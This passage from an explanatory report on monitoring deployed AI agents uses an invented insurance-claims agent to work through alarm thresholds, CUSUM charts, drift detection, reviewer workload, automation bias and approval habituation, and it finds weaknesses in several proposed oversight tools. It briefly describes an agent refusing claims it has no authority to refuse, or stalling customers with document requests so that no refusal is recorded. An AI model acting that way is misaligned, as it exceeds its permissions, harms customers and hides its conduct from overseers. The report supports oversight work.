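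1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

In more than a third of cases, the first month's audit would miss all of them, and an auditor looking for wrong payments might not notice the others. A trigger at the first occurrence needs a check on every claim, which is easy here because the claims system can list each claim that closed without a payment or a staff decision. Counting only formal refusals would not be enough, because an agent that can't select "refused" might keep asking for documents until the customer gives up.

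The agent's first refusal of a claim matters legally as well as internally. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the AI Act leaves these rules in place. A refusal is more likely than a payment to count as such a decision, because it denies a customer money that the contract may entitle them to. The regulation allows such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract, but the customer must then at least be able to obtain human review, give their side and contest the result. National insurance law may add rules on reasons or deadlines. A process that the insurer built around payments may have none of these safeguards.

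Its evidence has the same gap. The approval tests measured how often the agent wrongly pays claims but not how often it wrongly refuses them, because it was never supposed to refuse any. The data protection assessment and the notice to customers presumably describe an agent that sends every doubtful claim to a person. These documents were accurate when staff wrote them, but the insurer needs to replace them all before it can approve refusals.

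Suppose the insurer does the necessary work and allows the agent to refuse claims. The agent now refuses 300 of the 600 claims a month that it used to refer to staff. Refusals are then ordinary work, and the insurer can limit the rate of faulty ones. If it decides to review the agent when more than 1% of refusal letters fail to give an adequate reason, the limit is three letters a month. The random audit would include only about 15 refusals, so it would usually contain no faulty letter even at the limit. At first, staff could instead read all 300 letters, or 15 a day. They would read one letter for each referral they no longer receive, so the insurer would save little staff time until it had enough evidence to check fewer letters.

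| What the invented insurer has to know | Number | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved refusals that set off the trigger | 1 | Insurer |
| Faulty letters that lead to a review of the agent, once it may refuse | More than 1% of refusals | Insurer |
| Maximum age of the tests on refusals | 12 months, or until the model changes | Insurer |
| Time allowed to report most serious incidents, if the agent becomes high-risk through Annex III | 15 days | AI Act |
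| Start of most high-risk duties in that case | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |

The laws and guidance discussed here set dates, deadlines and fines, but they don't specify how many wrongful refusals are too many, how far an error rate may rise or how old a test may be. The organisation has to choose those limits itself, and it may have to justify them to a supervisor. If the insurer sets a limit of 1% and lets the agent run at 3% for months, its own records will show that it knew the limit had been exceeded. A limit of 10% would avoid that problem, but the insurer would have to explain how it arrived at that figure.

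## Choosing alarm levels: false alarms and late detection

An alarm level has to allow for chance, so it seldom equals the limit. The hypothetical insurer's limit is a true error rate of 1.5%, at which wrong payments of €400 each cost it €60,000 a month. Auditors check 125 random files a week, and at that rate they would find 1.9 wrong payments on average. If the insurer set its alarm at two, the nearest whole number, a healthy agent with an error rate of 1% would set it off in 36% of weeks, and an agent at the limit would fail to set it off in 44%.

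### A weekly count of wrong payments

The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events. If auditors find m wrong payments in an average week, the probability that they find exactly n in a given week is

P(n) = e⁻ᵐ × mⁿ ÷ n!

For a healthy agent, m is 125 × 1% = 1.25. The probabilities of finding zero, one, two and three wrong payments are 28.7%, 35.8%, 22.4% and 9.3%, which leaves 3.8% for four or more. If the insurer sets the alarm at four, a healthy agent will trigger it about once every 26 weeks.

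The alarm goes off at four errors in 125 files, a rate of 3.2%. This is more than twice the limit of 1.5%, so the alarm is slow to detect a modest breach. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of an alarm each week is about 24% and the average wait is about four weeks. For an agent at the limit, the weekly chance is about 12% and the average wait is eight weeks, but there is about a 1 in 13 chance that it will run for more than 20 weeks without an alarm.

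| Invented insurer's weekly audit | False alarms from a healthy agent (1%) | Average wait at 1.5% | Average wait at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 files, alarm at 3 | Every 8 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 125 files, alarm at 4 | Every 26 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| 125 files, alarm at 5 | Every 110 weeks | 24 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| 250 files, alarm at 6 | Every 24 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

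With the sample size fixed, the insurer can get earlier warnings only by accepting more false alarms. Doubling the sample shortens the waits by about a third at nearly the same false-alarm rate. But auditors would then read 50 files a day, which together with the 30 daily referrals would use all the staff's capacity.

The choice between alarm levels of three and four depends on the costs of false alarms and late detection. Suppose each false alarm costs €2,000 to investigate. A level of three would produce about five more false alarms a year than a level of four, costing about €10,000. If the error rate jumped to 2%, the agent would lose €10,000 a week more than at the approved rate. The lower level would catch this about two weeks sooner, saving about €19,000, so it would pay for itself if such jumps happened more than about once every two years. The insurer can only guess at that frequency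 when it first approves the agent. If late detection would also harm customers, that is a reason to accept more false alarms.

An alarm level can also be stricter than the limit. The insurer's claims system can count every claim of a kind missing from the approval tests, so the measured share of such claims has no sampling error. Suppose the limit for that share is 10%, the share is rising by one percentage point a month, and new tests take three months to prepare. The alarm should then go off at 7% or lower, because an insurer that waited until 10% would be over its limit for the three months it spent preparing the tests.

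### Adding up small excesses with a CUSUM chart

A separate test each week discards what auditors found in earlier weeks. Three wrong payments in one week mean little, but three a week for two months would be strong evidence of a problem. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart uses that evidence by keeping a running total:

1. Subtract a reference value, set somewhat above the healthy average, from this week's count.
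2. Add the result to last week's total.
3. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total reaches the alarm level.

The third step prevents a long run of good weeks from building up a credit that would hide later drift. For the reference value, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give a standard formula based on the healthy average m₀ and the higher average m₁ that the organisation wants to detect:

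k = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ ln(m₁ ÷ m₀).

For the invented insurer, m₀ is 1.25 and m₁, the average at the 1.5% limit, is 1.875. This gives k ≈ 1.54, which the insurer rounds to 1.5 wrong payments a week. It sets the alarm level at 6.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments found | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Count minus 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
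| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 | **6** |

The chart raises the alarm in week 10, although no week had four wrong payments. In weeks 5 to 10, auditors found 15 wrong payments in 750 files, or 2%. Slow drift tends to produce counts like these, which are slightly too high for many weeks before any single one looks alarming.

With a healthy agent, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 104 weeks, close to the rate for a weekly alarm at five. At the 1.5% limit, it would detect the problem in 14 weeks on average, compared with 24 for the weekly alarm. At 2%, it would take just under seven weeks instead of nine. CUSUM charts are most useful when false alarms have to be rare, and their advantage nearly disappears if the insurer can tolerate one every six months or so. A CUSUM alarm at 3.5 gives a false alarm about every 29 weeks and takes 7.7 weeks to detect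 a rate of 1.5%, while the weekly alarm at four takes 8.3.

The advantage is larger for small shifts in quantities that vary continuously, such as response times. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook on quality control, compares the two methods for normally distributed readings. If the average shifts by half a standard deviation, separate tests take 155 readings on average to detect it, while a CUSUM chart takes 38 and gives fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, separate tests are slightly faster, taking 2.0 readings on average compared with 2.6 for a CUSUM chart. Many organisations therefore use both. The invented insurer could add a weekly alarm at six, which would catch a sudden collapse in its first week and cause only about one extra false alarm every ten years.

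CUSUM charts date from the 1950s and are covered by an international standard, ISO's *Control charts*, but their use on language models is recent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed models with this family of methods, without presenting data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied the idea within single answers, to find where a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a trained version of CUSUM raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens (words or word fragments), counting only the cases it caught, while testing each token separately took 31.

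A moving baseline would hide slow drift here too, so the insurer should measure the excess from the approved 1%. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same weakness in a simulation, although their fixed-baseline charts raised alarms over harmless adaptation.

### When the healthy rate is itself uncertain

The calculations so far assume that a healthy agent's error rate is exactly 1%. In practice, the insurer has to estimate this rate, and an estimate that is too low will cause extra false alarms.

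Heidema and colleagues measured this effect using records of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in returning travellers. They estimated normal case numbers for 86 countries from three years of data, then ran CUSUM charts over the next seven years. When they treated the estimates as exact, the charts raised 26 alarms, of which 12 were false. When they based the alarm levels on a cautiously high estimate for each country, the charts raised only one false alarm but detected 9 real outbreaks instead of 14. The researchers counted an alarm as false if they found no report of an outbreak, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.

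The same correction would cause trouble for the hypothetical insurer. If its baseline is 15 errors in 1,500 files, the cautious estimate (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval) is 1.54%, above the 1.5% limit. An alarm level that treated 1.54% as healthy would be nearly useless for detecting a breach. With 60 errors in 6,000 files, the cautious estimate falls to 1.24%, which leaves some room below the limit. The insurer therefore needs a larger baseline to get both few false alarms and timely warnings.

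The Poisson formula also assumes that errors are independent. Xie points out that successive readings from a deployed model often depend on one another, because users and tools respond to earlier outputs. If a repair shop finds a wording that gets bad invoices paid, the wrong payments may arrive in clusters, and weekly counts will vary more than the formula predicts. The insurer can check for this by running its chart over past audits from a period when the agent was working normally and counting the alarms.

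The hypothetical insurer should also check that its chart can detect a problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the monitors had a 5% false-alarm rate and the best one detected only 6.7% of the changes, little better than an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time. In a related experiment, conversations meant to represent normal behaviour deteriorated from the first turn, leaving no healthy period to use as a baseline. A lack of alarms is weak evidence of stability if nobody has tested the monitor on known changes. The insurer could test its chart by adding errors to a copy of its old audit data and measuring how long the chart takes to react.

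### False alarms across many agents

Suppose the insurer grows to 60 agents and tracks five indicators for each. It tests all 300 indicators every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If every agent is healthy, it should expect

60 × 5 × 5% = 15 false alarms a week.

Suppose six of the indicators have really worsened and each test has an even chance of detecting the change. Of the insurer's 18 alarms a week, about three would be true, so staff would find nothing wrong five times out of six. They might reasonably start to assume the next alarm is false too.

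Making every test stricter reduces false alarms but delays detection. To limit false alarms to one every four weeks across all 300 indicators, the insurer would have to cut each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.08%. The claims agent's weekly audit would then raise an alarm at seven wrong payments. If the agent's error rate rose to 2%, the alarm would take an average of 70 weeks to occur.

England's hospital system has faced this problem on a larger scale. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that runs CUSUM charts on deaths at about 135 hospital trusts, for 122 diagnoses and procedures. Its designers kept the false-alarm rate very low, at 0.1% per chart per year, because frequent false alarms would have eroded confidence in the system. With so many charts, that still allows up to 17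 false alarms a year. Over the roughly three-year study, chance could account for 49 of 255 alerts (19%). But soon after it started, the system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care.

Hospitals typically received a letter three months after the total crossed the threshold, which added to the statistical delay. The insurer's eight-week wait would also grow if auditors took another fortnight to finish each week's files.

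After an alert, a hospital's risk-adjusted death rate fell by an average of 61% within nine months. Cecil and colleagues caution that some of this drop may be regression to the mean, because a reading that is high partly by chance will usually be lower next time. If a healthy claims agent sets off the weekly alarm with four wrong payments, auditors will probably find one or two the next week even if nobody changes the agent. A manager who had just rewritten the prompt could easily credit the rewrite for the improvement.

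Starting a CUSUM chart's running total at half the alarm level instead of zero can make the check after a repair more sensitive. In the textbook chapter's example, this "head start" cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### A two-stage alarm for changes in reasoning

Counts of errors reveal nothing about an agent that makes the same decisions for different reasons. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an alarm for this, using the averaged numerical representations (embeddings) of an agent's written reasoning that form their baseline. Their measure is the distance between the average for the approved runs and the average for the latest 100 runs:

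distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

The distance is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from existing data, to find how large a distance chance alone can produce. For an agent in the highest risk tier, the software draws 500 approved runs, allowing repeats, and averages them. It then draws another 100 from the same approved runs, averages those and measures the distance between the two averages. After 1,000 repetitions, it sets the alarm level at the distance that only 5% of the results exceed. The target share is 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the lowest.

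The sample sizes have to match those used in live monitoring. A simpler method splits the 500 approved runs in half and compares the halves, but an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100. The typical distance grows with 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes:

two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

live monitoring: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012.

A healthy agent's distance is typically about one and a half times what the simpler method expects. In the simulation, this mismatch caused healthy agents in the highest tier to exceed the alarm level about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In the lowest tier, which has only 50 approved runs, the mismatch instead more than doubled one agent's alarm level, so a serious change looked minor.

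When a reading exceeds the alarm level, people review a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The organisation quarantines the agent if the reading exceeds 1.5 times the alarm level, or if reviewers miss their deadline of 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on the risk tier. A quarantined agent has to pass the full approval tests again. The two stages let an organisation use a fairly sensitive alarm without stopping an agent each time the alarm goes off by chance, although a healthy agent could still be quarantined because its reviewers were busy.

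Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the method on 17 simulated agents. All 10 healthy agents stayed within bounds, with distances of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times their alarm levels. All seven agents with injected drift went straight to quarantine, with distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times their alarm levels.

The injected drift was large, which made this perfect separation easier to achieve. No agent landed between 1 and 1.5 times its alarm level, so the results don't show how well the review stage would work. They also provide little evidence about false alarms, because a correctly calibrated system with the chosen targets would have produced none among the 10 healthy agents slightly more than half the time. The simulation used synthetic data and a single random seed. It also drew healthy behaviour from a stable distribution, and Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that slow changes or correlated tasks in real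 use could make the alarm levels too tight.

Because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it decides, the hypothetical insurer would still need to count wrong payments and wrongful refusals.

An agent that works quickly also completes many windows of 100 runs. The insurer's agent is in the middle tier, with a 1% target, and completes five separate windows a day, or 100 a month. This measure alone would therefore produce about one false alarm a month.

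### Statistical significance and practical importance

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce it. With enough data, almost any change can pass that test. Suppose the invented insurer's agent referred 6.3% of its 120,000 claims last year, against an approved 6%. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 years of unchanged behaviour, so the agent has almost certainly changed. But the change adds only one or two files a day to the staff's work, so the technical team can simply record it unless those referrals involve some other harm.

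A very large statistical difference can also come from measuring normal variation too narrowly. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes monitoring the training of a small language model with alarm levels 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. Healthy runs still set off the alarm in all three tests, because the standard deviations reflected variation within a run, and healthy runs differed from one another by more than that. Similarly, an insurer that measured normal variation during one quiet month could get a false alarm when the first storm arrived.

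The opposite error, treating a non-significant change as harmless, is probably more dangerous. Suppose auditors find eight wrong payments in a month's 500 files instead of the expected five. A healthy agent would produce eight or more about 13% of the time, so the increase is not significant at the usual 5% level. Yet the best estimate of the error rate is now 1.6%, which would cost €64,000 a month and exceed the limit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 3.2%, or about €28,000 to €126,000 a month, so the agent could be healthy or could be losing twice what the insurer will accept.

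Narayanan and Nagaraj describe a reading above their alarm level as "necessary but not sufficient" for remedial action. Such a reading is a good reason to investigate before stopping an agent, but the eight wrong payments show why an organisation shouldn't always require statistical significance before acting. Some events warrant action without a statistical test, such as an agent's first refusal of a claim when it has no authority to refuse any.

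Comparing the whole confidence interval for an error rate with the limit is more useful than asking whether the rate has changed. If the interval lies entirely below 1.5%, the insurer has good evidence that the agent is within its limit, even if its error rate has risen. If the interval lies entirely above 1.5%, the agent has almost certainly exceeded the limit. If the interval includes 1.5%, the insurer needs more data, but one extra audit may not be enough. If auditors checked another 500 files and found eight more wrong payments, the interval would still run from 0.9% to 2.6%. The insurer therefore has to decide beforehand whether to treat an unclear result as a breach.

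## Checking the limits against what overseers can handle

An alarm helps only if somebody has time to investigate it and can act before the harm becomes unacceptable. An organisation can check both conditions in advance by estimating how much of its reviewers' capacity the agent's cases will take up and how much extra harm will accumulate before somebody stops the agent.

### Workload and waiting times

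When the invented insurer approves its agent, staff examine 30 referrals and 25 audit files a day. They can manage 80, so their workload is

(30 + 25) ÷ 80 ≈ 69%.

Delays become serious well before the workload reaches 100%, because a team that is nearly always busy has no quiet hours in which to catch up. The simplest queueing model gives the average wait as a multiple of the time it takes to examine one file:

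load ÷ (1 − load).

Eighty files in an eight-hour day is one every six minutes, which gives the waits in the table.

| Claims referred at the invented insurer | Files a day, with audits | Workload | Load ÷ (1 − load) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (approved) | 55 | 69% | 2.2 | 13 minutes |
| 8.6% | 68 | 85% | 5.7 | 34 minutes |
| 10.2% | 76 | 95% | 19 | 114 minutes |
| 11% | 80 | 100% | no limit | grows without end |

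The model assumes that files arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that the time each one takes varies widely (an exponential distribution). It also treats the team as a single fast reviewer who takes files in order. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) makes the same assumptions about arrivals and examination times but allows for several reviewers. If the hypothetical insurer had four reviewers who each took 24 minutes per file, the first three waits would be about 8, 28 and 107 minutes. A hailstorm that brought hundreds of claims in one afternoon would break the independence assumption and make the waits longer. The estimated waits are therefore rough, but the steep rise near full capacity doesn't depend on the exact figures.

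Absences matter more than the average wait. If one of the four reviewers is ill, capacity falls to 60 files. The workload is then 92% of capacity at the approved referral rate and 113% if the agent refers 8.6% of claims. An alarm at 85% makes sense only if the insurer can borrow staff. Otherwise, it should set the alarm at 75%, which corresponds to a referral rate of 7%.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the organisation can still reverse the action. Suppose the invented insurer could recall a payment within an hour and put suspicious payments in the same queue. At a workload of 85%, the average wait of 34 minutes would pass this test, but under the simple model 19% of files would wait more than an hour, so a limit on the share of late reviews would be safer than a limit on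 the average wait.

When the wait for review is too long, *SARC* allows the organisation to add reviewers, refer fewer cases or block that kind of action. If no reviewer is available in time, the system must refuse the action by default. For a claims agent, that should mean holding the payment rather than rejecting the claim, because an automatic rejection would harm the customer.

Drift can also increase the need for review just when reviewers are busiest. In Wang and Rachev's model, software scores each case for risk and sends it to people if the score exceeds a set level. The best policy raises that level as the queue grows and lowers it as the system becomes less reliable. These adjustments conflict when the system drifts while the queue is long, and beyond a certain combination of volume and drift, no policy can maintain safety and keep the queue from growing without limit. The model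 is mathematical and uses no field data. It also assumes that the person or software setting the level knows at once when reliability has changed. The hypothetical insurer relies on weekly audits, so it might not know for weeks.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant might not help. *Queue & AI* (2026), another queueing model, finds that AI can lengthen waits even when it reduces the average human time per task. The assistant relieves an overloaded team only if checking its output and redoing work after missed errors together take less time than doing the work by hand.

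### When fewer referrals are a bad sign

A falling workload can be more dangerous than a rising one. If the invented agent refers only 3% of claims, staff have 40 files a day and a workload of 50%. The team looks comfortable, but each month the agent now decides 300 claims that a person would previously have read. The random audit would include only about 15 of them.

The agent used to find these claims doubtful, so they probably contain more errors than average. If it wrongly paid 20% of them, the insurer would make 60 more wrong payments a month. That would bring the total to 160 and the loss to €64,000, above the insurer's limit of €60,000.

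The insurer therefore needs a lower alarm level for referrals as well as an upper one. It expects 150 referrals a week. An alarm at fewer than 120 would almost certainly catch a fall in the referral rate to 3% in the first week. If the counts varied only at random, it would give a false alarm less than once in three years. Real counts will vary more, but referrals are still much easier to monitor than wrong payments because the insurer can count all of them.

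### Automation bias

These calculations assume that staff examine the 80th file as carefully as the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss problems that the system did not flag, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). At the invented insurer, a reviewer might approve a payment because the agent recommended it, or overlook a forged invoice because the agent raised no concern.

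Mondaq's commentary argues that automation bias is a predictable response to a system that is usually right, so reminders to review carefully will not eliminate it. The invented agent, for example, wrongly pays only 1% of claims, so an auditor who marked every file correct without opening it would be right 99% of the time. People also get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it, according to the human-factors research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

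Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this kind of oversight with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the failures where they rated their confidence, they gave it four or five out of five.

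Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference may be time spent on the repair, so it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a claims team might check a few files carefully after a scandal and then go back to checking as it did before.

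There is less direct evidence on volume. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer would be 60% reliable by the 45th. Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulation still shows how sending more cases to staff could reduce safety, and an organisation can test whether its own reviewers tire in this way.

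Automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did their real job. Experienced claims handlers may therefore be less prone to automation bias than laboratory participants, but code reviewers seem to check less over time even at work.

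### How approval habits change with experience

Users of Claude Code can approve the agent's actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study in which new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the figure at over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

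Experienced users still appear to be paying attention. They interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text. Many seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic also notes that the default setting requires approval of every action, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

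Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the latest. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. These figures pool all reviewers, so the most frequent reviewers may have had more influence on the later figures. Between the early and late halves of each reviewer's history, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

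Better code could explain the rise in approvals, because all four of the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and concede that they can't rule this out. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. They consider habituation more likely because approvals rose most among reviewers whose comments fell most. But good code also needs fewer comments, so better code could explain that pattern too.

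The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because files spent longer in the queue. A manager who saw only that figure might think reviewers were taking more care.

People who carefully review an agent's output can still be careless about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than others, so awareness alone seems to be weak protection. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

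Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files.

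All this evidence comes from programmers. Claims staff may form different habits, but an organisation shouldn't assume they will check as carefully after a year as they did in the first week.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can measure review quality by planting cases with known faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends mixing them into reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. For cases taken from past work, it suggests establishing the right answer with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers find under their usual load.

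The hypothetical insurer could plant 40 faulty files a month, or two a day, which would raise its workload from 69% to 71% of capacity. Suppose staff catch 36 of the 40 at that workload but only 24 in a trial month at 76 files a day. This would suggest that they can get through 80 files a day but can't examine them all properly. If further trials showed that quality began to fall at 65 files, the insurer should use 65 as the capacity. Its approved workload of 55 files would then be 85% of capacity instead of 69%, even though the agent and the team had not changed.

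*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the agent. These measures take less work than planting errors but are harder to interpret, because a low rate of overruling could mean that the agent is good or that nobody is checking.

Changing how auditors review cases may also help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on AI if they decide before seeing its recommendation. The insurer could hide the agent's decision from auditors until they have recorded their own. Mondaq's commentary recommends random checks outside the normal queue, so that reviewers can't predict which cases will get a second look.

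### Extra harm before a stop

The speed condition compares the harm an organisation will bear with the harm that drift can cause before the agent stops:

extra harm = extra harm per week × weeks to detect, decide and stop.

If the invented agent's error rate doubles to 2%, it makes 25 more wrong payments a week than at the approved rate, costing €10,000. The weekly audit takes about four weeks on average to detect this. If the insurer then needs a week to decide and can stop the agent within minutes, the extra loss is

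€10,000 × (4 + 1) = €50,000.

Suppose the insurer is willing to lose up to an extra €40,000 from one episode of drift, the amount it normally loses to wrong payments in a month. Its current arrangements then fail the speed condition, even though its workload is fine. It has several ways to reduce the loss.

| Change at the invented insurer | Average weeks before a stop | Average extra loss | Drawback |
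|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | €50,000 | Exceeds €40,000 |
| Decide on the day of the alarm | 4 | €40,000 | Little time to rule out a false alarm |
| Audit 250 files a week, alarm at 6 errors | 3.6 | €36,000 | Workload reaches 100% |
| Audit 125 files a week, alarm at 3 errors instead of 4 | 3.2 | €32,000 | About five more false alarms a year |

The last option looks best, but the figures are averages. Even with an alarm at three errors, about one episode in six would cost more than €40,000. With the current alarm at four errors, about one in nine would go undetected for more than eight weeks and cost at least €100,000. An insurer that couldn't survive such a loss should plan for slow detection as well as the average case.

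If overworked auditors miss 40% of the wrong payments in their files, they will measure a true error rate of 2% as 1.2%. The alarm at four errors then takes about 15 weeks on average to go off, instead of four, and the extra loss rises to about €160,000. The insurer could therefore fail the speed condition by ignoring the workload condition.

The same formula applies to harm to customers. In the earlier invented example, the agent began to wrong 30 more postal customers a month. If the insurer took three months to notice and stop this, the agent would wrong 90 more people. The insurer might later repay them, but repayment wouldn't undo harm such as a month without heating.

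### Automatic stops and narrower permissions

An automatic stop removes the delay while people decide, but it can't act before there is a signal. If the invented insurer stopped its agent automatically after each audit alarm, it would save only one week out of five, because the other four are spent on detection. The agent would also stop for every false alarm.

Automatic stops are most useful against fast failures that software can recognise. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent pay every approved claim twice. At the usual 470 payments a day, averaging €400, the insurer would lose about €188,000 a day and reach its €40,000 tolerance in under two hours, too quickly for a weekly audit to prevent it. A cap of €300,000 on total daily payments would stop the agent only after it had paid about €150,000 in duplicates. Blocking second payments on the same claim in the payment system would prevent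 the loss, and an attempted second payment could trigger the stop.

If harm builds up faster than people can respond and software can't detect it, narrower permissions are the only remaining protection short of withdrawing the agent, because they limit the damage before anyone notices a problem. For example, a lower payment cap might halve the average wrong payment to €200. The 2% error rate would then cost an extra €5,000 a week, or €25,000 over five weeks. But claims above the cap would go to staff. If even 5% of all claims exceeded it, staff would receive 25 more files a day and reach full capacity. The insurer would then have to hire more reviewers or find a different restriction.

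Some restrictions reduce overseers' workload instead. A coding agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software approves its actions automatically because they can't affect anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The protection depends on how well the sandbox is configured.

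### RiskGate's condition

Marín and Chaudhary propose an automatic rule for deciding when risk exceeds capacity. Their software, RiskGate, is meant to allow an action only if

S ≥ B + ε,

where B is an estimate of unobserved risk and ε is a safety margin. B combines the risk from drift, unequal treatment of groups, and sequences of actions that look harmless one by one. S is easy to misread as the overseers' capacity to respond. In fact it measures the agent's observed capacity to act correctly, which RiskGate estimates mainly from how well an action fits the agent's normal behaviour. The rule would give the same answer whether the invented insurer had four reviewers available or none.

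RiskGate does not compute this inequality directly either. It blocks an action when the agent's recent behaviour differs too much from its reference behaviour, or when another rule forbids the action. Separately, it calculates a "viability index" from the room left before the agent reaches each of three limits:

index = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin.

A margin of 1 means the agent is as far as possible from the limit, and a margin of 0 means the agent has reached it. The software predicts when the index will reach 0 by fitting a straight line to its last 50 values.

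Marín and Chaudhary's worked example shows the danger of this average. A loan agent gradually treats a minority group worse. After 300 applications, the fairness margin has fallen to 0.376, but the other two margins are still high and the index is 0.76. The software predicts that the index will reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but the agent would cross the fairness limit after only 181 more. Marín and Chaudhary call this kind of error conservative, but it is unsafe because it overestimates the time left to respond. In the example, a separate limit on the disparity between groups triggers the response in time.

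That response is automatic, so it avoids the delay of a human decision. It can only tighten thresholds or stop the agent. Loosening thresholds takes either a person or a separate, slower process that learns from past results which drift threshold works best. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that RiskGate can keep an agent within its limits without stopping it only if tightening outpaces drift. This is their closest equivalent to the speed condition, and they assume it without proof. Tighter thresholds also block more actions, which may create more work for staff, so an organisation using RiskGate would still have to check staff workload separately.

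Marín and Chaudhary have written the software but report no measured detection rates, false alarms or response times. Their examples apply the equations to assumed numbers. They say they prefer false alarms to missed violations, but the scoring that adjusts RiskGate's drift threshold penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly.

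## Deciding in advance what happens when a limit is crossed

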